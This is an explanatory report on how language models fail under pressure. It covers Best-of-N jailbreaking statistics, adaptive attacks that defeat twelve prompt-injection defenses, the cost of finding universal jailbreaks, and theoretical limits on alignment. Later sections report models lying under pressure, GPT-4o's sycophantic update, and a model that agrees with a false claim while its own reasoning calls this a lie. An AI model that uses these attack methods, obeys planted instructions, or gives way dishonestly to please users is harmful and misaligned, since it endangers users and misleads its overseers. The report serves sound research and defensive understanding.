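Even a small minimum chance of an unsafe answer is enough for repeated attempts to succeed on almost every request. If that chance were at least 1% on each attempt, fewer than 1 in 20,000 requests would get only safe answers in 1,000 attempts. In the worked example, which has no minimum, about 1 in 10 would.

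Halder and colleagues tested this by adding crafted text to each request. An algorithm had optimized the text to weaken refusals. Without it, the success rate grew as a power law with the number of attempts. With it, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent toward exponential growth, and longer text generally strengthened the effect. The curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even with the added text. They derived both patterns from a physics model of disordered magnets, in which the crafted text acts like an external magnetic field. They used general-purpose text, so their results may understate the effect of text tailored to one model, and they didn't test models with additional defenses.

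Biroli suspects that the exponential stage comes from the finite size of the test. Once the model has complied with all but the hardest request on the list, the remaining failure rate falls exponentially at a pace set by that request, even if a longer list would have continued along something like a power law. The faster growth that Schaeffer and colleagues explained for Llama 3 8B has the same cause. Their disagreement matters for forecasts at very large budgets, but less for an attacker, because a higher *p* saves attempts either way. When Hughes and colleagues combined random changes with a separately prepared attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% fell from 6,000 to 274.

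### Persistence without learning

Best-of-N sampling doesn't learn from earlier attempts, so the hundredth is no more likely to succeed than the first. The attacker only needs to recognize a success. Guided search uses the model's answers to choose the next attempt, so *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, can rise during the search. Attackers who adapt to a particular defense, sometimes with expert help, can do far better than repetition alone.

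Yet an attacker gains an advantage over an ordinary user just by repeating a request, even without learning anything from the attempts. In the worked example, someone who asks once gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, while someone who asks 100 times gets one for 70% of requests. If a harmful tendency had the same elicitation probabilities, a user who asked once would encounter it 5% of the time, and nobody would keep asking in order to bring it out. Rare failures still add up over billions of requests, even if each user asks only once, so they need their own forecasts.

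The attacker still has to recognize a good answer. This is easy for an insulting poem but hard for a chemical procedure, where a wrong answer may look convincing to someone who doesn't already know the procedure. In one experiment, repeated attempts got three models to give harmful answers to 67, 22 and 15 of 100 requests. Zhang and colleagues graded those answers and found specific, usable details for only 24, 8 and 1 of the requests. Success rates from Best-of-N studies are therefore a better measure of how often a model fails to refuse than of how much an attacker gains.

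### Newer models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three more recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. A result counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful. Fixed disguises, which don't adapt to the model's responses, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. The most effective guided search succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Fable 5 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1. It usually succeeded early, and just over half of its successes on the two Fable models came at the first step, so much of its advantage came from a better-written opening request.

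These rates are far below those of 2024, but they measure something different. Franco tried each of six fixed disguises once per request and allowed guided search only a few rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.6% rate on a single plain attempt did not predict its 78% rate after 10,000 attempts. Franco's results show that today's models resist simple disguises on the first try, but not how they would respond to thousands of tries.

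Some recent results for prompt injection do give success rates by number of attempts. They concern planted instructions, so they are weak evidence about refusals, but the curves have a similar shape. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, whose strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded over 99% of the time. The worked example's 5%, 30% and 70% are much closer to the measured rates.

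The success of repeated attacks can depend as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Later models have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on another Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes rates of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't always make such comparisons, because only some developers publish the figures. Of the four whose safety documents VentureBeat compared in 2026, only Anthropic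 showed how the success rate of prompt injection grew with the number of attempts.

A long run of failed attempts is evidence only about the kind of attempt that was made. If 6,000 independent attempts with the same chance of success all fail, that chance is probably below 1 in 2,000. Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts, and warned that this did not guarantee it would withstand someone with a more sophisticated approach.

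### Limits on attempts and the shape of the curve

A company that runs a model on its own servers can make repeated attempts difficult by limiting how many requests an account sends and banning accounts that keep repeating a refused request. Researchers who test a model through its programming interface usually leave these measures out. Franco notes that monitoring and filters would further reduce attackers' success in the real world.

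Lower limits help more because the attacker's success rate rises fastest over the first few attempts. In the worked example, a cap of 20 attempts per request would hold that rate to 43%, and a cap of five to 19%. Hughes and colleagues found that between 53% and 71% of their successes on Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts. A cap of five would also affect honest people who rephrase a question after an unnecessary refusal. Attackers can spread attempts over several accounts, though each account adds cost and another chance of detection. None of these measures protects a model whose weights are public, since an attacker can run it privately as often as their hardware allows.

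The other option is to change the model or add a filter, and the formula distinguishes two kinds of improvement. If a defense divides every *p* by ten, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same result, but the exponent stays the same. In the worked example, success after 1,000 attempts would fall from 90% to 70%, the previous rate after 100 attempts, so a patient attacker catches up. A defense that moves more requests close to *p* = 0 reduces the exponent, so each further gain takes more attempts. If it brings *p* to exactly zero for some requests, the success rate levels off below 100%.

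Hughes discussed this with readers under *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong. Hughes agreed with a reader that, for a different attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, training a model on examples of the attack had only shifted the curve and left the exponent unchanged. But circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, seemed to change the exponent of the Best-of-N curve slightly. The study had found a 52% success rate against a Llama model with circuit breaking, compared with 94% for a similar model without it. Hughes predicted that classifiers that screen requests and answers would change the exponent significantly.

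Zhang and colleagues give one reason a filter's design matters. Some defenses have the model judge a request in the same step as answering it. Each attempt then produces a new safety decision along with a new answer, so an attacker can repeat the request until the decision is lenient. A separate check with no randomness always gives the same verdict on the same text, so repeating an unchanged request doesn't help an attacker get past it. The attacker can still reword the request, and the check then has to recognize it in every form it might take.

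## Deliberate attacks on defended language models

An attacker can work out what a filter blocks and write a request that it misses. This is an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defense it faces. Developers have more often tested defenses on fixed lists of attacks that worked on some earlier model. They can't tell from a good score on such a list whether a defense resists attacks in general or has only learned to recognize the ones on the list.

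Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve recent defenses with attacks fitted to each one. The defenses' creators had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the fitted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

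Researchers in image recognition had already spent about a decade publishing defenses against images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, and other researchers kept breaking those defenses with variants of simple, known attacks. They learned that a claim of robustness means little until someone has tried hard to break that specific defense. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language models had fallen below even the standard of ten years earlier.

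### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Ten of the twelve defenses faced prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions for an agent to read. When an agent summarizes someone's email, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails all reach the model as text. The model has learned to follow instructions in text, and it has to infer which ones come from someone it should obey. If an email contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger, the agent may do so.

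The safety behavior here is to treat the emails as information and ignore any orders in them. A jailbreaker works against the developer's wishes, usually to get harmful content, whereas someone who plants an injection works against the user's wishes. The likely harms of an injection are leaked private data, deleted files, or messages sent in the user's name.

This kind of attacker often gets less feedback than a jailbreaker, because the agent's reply goes to the victim. But the attacker can first test the text on the same agent from their own account, then leave the finished version on a web page until other people's agents read it.

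### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Each automated attack ran in a loop in which a program made an attempt, received a score for how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to write the next attempt, much as KataGo's adversary had learned from its games. The researchers assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and knew how the defense worked. Cryptographers have long made the second assumption. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, since an automated judge can be wrong.

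| Approach | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra text in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
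| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The relevant comparison is between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defense. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks from a benchmark's fixed list succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, fixed-list attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. These differences between fixed and adaptive attacks, roughly 50- to 100-fold, understate the gap between an ordinary user and an attacker, because even the fixed list consisted of attacks.

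Circuit breaking had nearly halved the success rate of repeated attempts, but the adaptive attack succeeded on every request. Training on attacks can still produce real robustness, as it did in image recognition when training kept generating new attacks on the current version of the network. It failed when the attacks came from a list prepared in advance.

Detectors are separate, smaller models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks malicious. Many injections that got past them looked harmless out of context. A detector strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

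MELON and Data Sentinel rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. An attack program given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given a full description succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the attack success rate by about 19 percentage points, which is useful but far from enough to make the agent secure.

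The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. One success by any of several hundred people counted, so the contestants' figure describes a large group of attackers better than a typical individual. It is still relevant to popular AI products, which do face many attackers.

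Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could break each defense with any amount of effort, and they consider a defense insecure even if breaking it takes a cluster of GPUs a day. Their results therefore provide little information about how much effort or computation an attack needs. They also mostly attacked one defense at a time, whereas a large company can combine several with account bans and human review.

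### Attackers that adapt from one message to the next

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a rough idea of how much a small amount of adaptation helps an attacker. In its 21 scenarios, language models attacked other language models. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could change its approach after seeing each response. The defending model treated each message as the start of a new conversation, so earlier messages couldn't weaken its resistance to later ones.

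Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. These figures don't show whether attackers learned between rounds or just had more tries, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. In either case, a one-message test can greatly understate how often attacks succeed.

The weaknesses were also hard to predict from the averages. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates on Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time on Opus and 7% on GPT-5.4. Three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. A developer who tests with only one attacking model, even the best one, may therefore miss more than half of the successful attacks that a varied group would find.

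In *Proprietary Problems*, the networking company Cisco compared single-message attacks with longer exchanges on 15 commercial models. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% in longer exchanges for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off rose by more than 54 percentage points. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer exchanges. With reasoning mode on, the success rate of long attacks on the same Grok model was about 45 points lower. A customer who uses the model through someone else's product might not know which mode is on.

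### Hours of expert work

A universal jailbreak works across a whole range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies contrasted it with a single toxic reply. Someone can use a universal jailbreak over many exchanges to keep getting accurate and harmful information. That makes it the most valuable thing an attacker can find, because the attacker doesn't need to search for a new jailbreak for each request.

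The institute, a government body known as UK AISI, tests leading models by trying to find such jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

UK AISI compared how much effort it took to jailbreak two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the increase between the two models to additional layers of protection, such as safety training, filters that check conversations in real time,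 and faster fixes for jailbreaks once they are discovered.

The increase did not extend to everything. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended topics, and the testers often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on other topics. Some recent models from other companies gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even within one topic, some models answered certain malicious requests directly, with no jailbreak at all. (A filter built for biology does nothing for requests about fraud, and it is harder to police topics where most questions are innocent.)

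UK AISI found that a model's capability is only weakly related to how well it withstands attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their robustness to attacks from a public contest. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands inputs that a weaker monitoring model does not. UK AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defenses.

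The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak has not kept rising in the figures published since. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because six hours on cybersecurity and seven on biology are not comparable. Expert time may also become a poorer measure of the effort an attack requires, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

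### Developers search too

OpenAI searched for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before releasing it in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the automated part of this search used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls each. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

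That 0% comes from a fixed test, because by then OpenAI knew the attack and had built a defense against it. UK AISI ran the adaptive test, and in every round its experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before release, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

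These testers had help that a criminal would lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and see how the filters classified each attempt. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off some protections so that testers could study the rest. An outsider would presumably need more than a few hours. But UK AISI has only one team with limited time, and anyone can try to attack a released model.

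OpenAI's plan is meant to work even if some jailbreaks succeed. A serious cyberattack takes the model dozens to hundreds of steps, and an attacker without a universal jailbreak has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If each of 50 steps had a 90% chance of getting through, and one failure ended the attempt, the attack would succeed only 0.5% of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Needing many successes puts this attacker at a disadvantage, whereas an attacker who needs a single answer benefits from repeated tries. The disadvantage holds only if failures have consequences, which is why OpenAI combines its filters with reviews, restrictions and bans for accounts that keep triggering them. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the same trick works at every step.

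Honest users pay for some of this protection. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they also get in the way of legitimate work. It lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model and gives vetted security researchers wider access. In biology it moved the line slightly the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless test requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, while the share of the most severe requests that it answered unsafely rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. (These figures are for the model alone, without the filters.)

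Defenses against prompt injection have improved in a similar way. On a set of known injections against search and tool use, OpenAI's robustness score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set, which tests the model's connections to outside services, the score reached 1.000, so that test can no longer show improvement. As with KataGo, the developer now trains its own adversary. In August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, which it trains through self-play to discover new attacks.

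The newest results show further improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated searches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell by a factor of nearly five, though OpenAI chose the attacks. These figures don't measure how many expert hours it would take to develop a new universal jailbreak for Astra.

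### What existence proofs settle

Each round of fixes may leave another jailbreak to find, and some theorists have argued that this process can't end.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues made an early argument of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treated a model's behavior as a mixture of a good component and a bad one, where α is the weight of the bad one. When the model reads a text *s*, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the bad component will produce what comes next:

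odds after *s* = [α / (1 − α)] · [P_bad(*s*) / P_good(*s*)]

Suppose training has reduced α to one in a million, and each sentence of some text is ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. Six such sentences multiply the odds of the bad component by a million, which makes them about even. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences. The length of text the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making a behavior rarer offers little protection unless training removes it entirely.

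The result assumes that the model divides up in this way and that some sentences favor the bad component this consistently. Even if both assumptions hold, the result only puts an upper limit on how long the text has to be. It doesn't identify the text, and there are astronomically many possible texts nine sentences long.

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reached a more general conclusion by adapting Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as an axiom produces a new system that also has unprovable true statements. In Vassilev's version, guardrails take the place of axioms, and no finite set of them stops every adversarial prompt. Adding a guardrail for each failure leaves other failures to find.

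The theorem is about systems that have to remain useful. Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that blocks undesirable prompts and still processes acceptable ones, so a system that refuses everything does not qualify.

Neither proof establishes how much work it takes to find an attack. An attack can exist and still be impractical to find, as encryption shows. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key always has a key that opens it, and anyone could find it by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but at a trillion guesses per second that would take around ten billion billion years. People can therefore safely ignore the fact that a working key exists. Language models have no comparable guarantee, since nobody has shown that finding a jailbreak must be hard, and experts keep finding them in an afternoon.

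Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, draws much the same lesson. According to NIST's article about the proof, the proof does not show attackers how to find exploits. He recommends that defenders constantly search for exploits, make continual updates, and build systems that limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

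### What a jailbreak costs

The nonprofit FAR.AI, whose chief executive, Adam Gleave, also worked on the KataGo attacks, has put dollar figures on this. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes tests of four leading models. The researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or cybersecurity.

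Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200 for this method. Random combinations alone produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, so an attacker would need little expertise.

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 attacks from FAR.AI, although UK AISI's experts had broken its safeguards in every round, often within hours. This may be partly because OpenAI had fixed UK AISI's jailbreaks by the time of release, and because UK AISI had inside information. FAR.AI's attacks also did not adapt. Gleave explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be. An expert who charged $500 an hour and needed eight hours would cost $4,000, well under $14,200, so hiring the right expert,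 if one is willing, may be the cheapest way to break a well-defended model.

Whether an attacker bothers depends on more than the cost of the search. Let *S* be that cost, *n* the number of times people use the jailbreak before the developer fixes it, and *v* what each use is worth to them. The search pays off if

*n* · *v* > *S*

With *S* at $4,000, a jailbreak that 1,000 people each use once before the developer fixes it costs $4 per use. If the developer fixes it after ten uses, it costs $400 per use. Developers can therefore make an attack unprofitable by fixing it quickly, even when they can't make it hard to find. This works only for models that they run themselves. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals and turn off its filters, and no later fix will reach that copy.

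The claim that narrow safety behavior does more damage than an equally narrow harmful tendency is therefore strongest when *S* is small and *n* is large. A refusal that fails on one phrasing in a million protects almost nobody if finding that phrasing costs $58 and copying it is free. If the phrasing costs several thousand dollars to find and works for only a few days, the same refusal stops casual misuse but not determined attackers, such as a well-funded group planning a biological attack, which $14,200 would not deter. These attackers are fewer but may also be the most dangerous.

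Attackers can also avoid the best-defended model by choosing the cheapest one that is good enough for their purpose, so one company's expensive safeguards mostly protect abilities that no weaker model has yet. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time others have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer looks short in cybersecurity, where UK AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

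## Honesty that gives way under pressure

An attacker who wants help with a weapon has to look for a lapse in a model's refusals, but an ordinary user who is wrong about something and wants the model to agree may cause a lapse in honesty without trying to.

A model is honest when what it says matches what it otherwise indicates it believes. *Honest Behavior* (Cooper, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on people, calls this part of honesty "belief-speaking". A model's belief can simply be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the conversation pushes it toward another. Honesty differs from accuracy, which depends on whether the belief is true. A model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia is inaccurate but honest. A model that answers Canberra to a neutral question but Sydney to a user who insists on it is dishonest, even though its belief is correct.

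### Scenarios that reward a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty in this sense with 1,500 scenarios, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve another aim. In about a quarter of the scenarios, for example, the model's instructions contain the true facts but encourage it to tell the user something else.

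The researchers also asked each model about the same fact neutrally, three times over, and added two related questions if the answer was yes or no. A second language model worked out what each answer asserted. If *S* is what the model asserts under pressure and *B* is the belief it shows otherwise, then

honesty score = 1 − P(*S* ≠ *B*)

Evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief do not count as lies. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on the benchmark, these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total. A model that scores 70% may therefore have told the truth less than half the time.

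Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its answers matched the benchmark's result 83.6% of the time, which makes it hard to attribute the false statements to confusion.

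These figures don't show how often the models lie to ordinary users. Scale Labs explains that people wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven particular models, so the scenarios were themselves the product of a search. Newer models are tested on a fixed list of prompts aimed at older ones, which has the same weakness as a fixed list of jailbreaks.

Scores since then vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a score of around 45% for several models, including the coding model it is about, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a modified version of the test, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that dishonesty fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* then gives dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. By then xAI had stopped counting answers in which the model was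 obviously playing a role, so an unknown part of the drop from 27% comes from the change in grading. The change is defensible, since playing a role isn't lying, but anyone comparing honesty scores across companies, or across one company's models, has to check what counted as a lie.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Outside deliberate tests such as MASK, ordinary ChatGPT users encountered an unplanned lapse in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring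 the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A sycophantic model adjusts its verdict to the listener, so it will often give one person an answer it would not give another. This isn't always strictly dishonest, because nobody had separately asked the model for its assessment of each business plan it praised.

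OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose a user submits a flawed plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

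candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

The two are equal at *w* = 0.4. Training favors candor at a weight of 0.35 and flattery at 0.45. If the weight starts at 0.33, two changes that each raise it by 0.05 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favor flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations of behavior looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Before the launch, OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who liked it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly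 off, but OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval is a poor guard against this failure because users tend to like it. A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologize or make up by as much as 28%, yet participants still preferred the sycophantic models. One of the researchers told reporters that delivering the same content in a more neutral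 tone made no difference, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by toning down the compliments.

Other companies have had trouble keeping sycophancy down too. Gizmodo noted that xAI's own measure, which tests models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, rose from 0.07 to about 0.2 with Grok 4.1. The rate fell to 0.04 with Grok 4.20. But xAI also ran a second test, using two versions of real conversations in which the user held opposite opinions, for instance that aliens are or aren't real. Grok 4.20's replies differed substantially in 35% of these pairs, hardly better than the 36% for Grok 4. A model can apparently learn to reject false claims, such as that baking soda contains nitrogen, while still adapting its answers to the user's opinion on questions without a settled answer.

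### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

GPT-4o was trained on approval from many people over many conversations, but one person can have a similar effect within a single conversation by refusing to accept an answer. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SPINE* by having a language model play a confident, persistent and mistaken user. The simulated user sees only the tested model's replies, never concedes, and answers each one with a new one-sentence argument. The conversation ends when the tested model endorses the false claim in its own voice and without conditions, or after 25 turns. One set of 100 conversations started from questions that assume a false fact, and another from requests for advice based on a stereotype.

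| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The table shows how often each model had given in. The figures for false facts include two to eight conversations per model in which the model didn't have the right answer to begin with. Gemini and DeepSeek would look equal in a five-turn test, but by the tenth turn Gemini had given in on 93% of the false facts and DeepSeek on 76%.

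Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted pressure better on stereotypes because safety training explicitly penalizes endorsing them, while no comparable training teaches a model to stand by a correct fact when someone keeps disputing it. If so, the models' honesty is narrow, as a trained habit would be expected to be.

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically and maintained this for eleven turns, but agreed with the user on the twelfth. In its reasoning on that turn, the model called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. The right answer still appeared in the reasoning in 83% of DeepSeek's failures on false facts and in half of Claude Sonnet 5's. These cases directly meet the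 definition of dishonesty because the model's statement contradicts what it indicates elsewhere in the same turn.

Pressure was far more effective when the user responded to each of the model's replies. Against DeepSeek, this approach succeeded 50% of the time within five turns, compared with 20% for fixed scripts from an earlier benchmark. Randomness seems to have mattered little, unlike in Best-of-N sampling. DeepSeek gave in between 91% and 93% of the time at four settings of the parameter that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Emotional appeals worked best. The model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 20.0% of those that used a fallacious logical argument.

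The last columns describe an unusually stubborn user, since few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user as well as judging the replies, although a human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88%. Milder pressure has smaller effects in the same direction. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophantic answers to medical questions in 2.53% of single exchanges and 6.99% of longer ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only questions that a model had shown it could answer correctly, and in all three models tested, repeating a wrong opinion changed more answers than stating it once. Giving way is not inevitable, since gpt-oss-120b stayed below 1% in both settings of the medical study. It also did unusually well on MASK.

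Anthropic looked for sycophancy in real use by sampling a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and selecting those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). People can put the model in a context where it is least candid without trying to make it fail, simply by bringing one side of a quarrel or a belief they care about. Anthropic reports that new training data halved the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and improved other topics as well, so candor can spread beyond the situations in which a model learned it.

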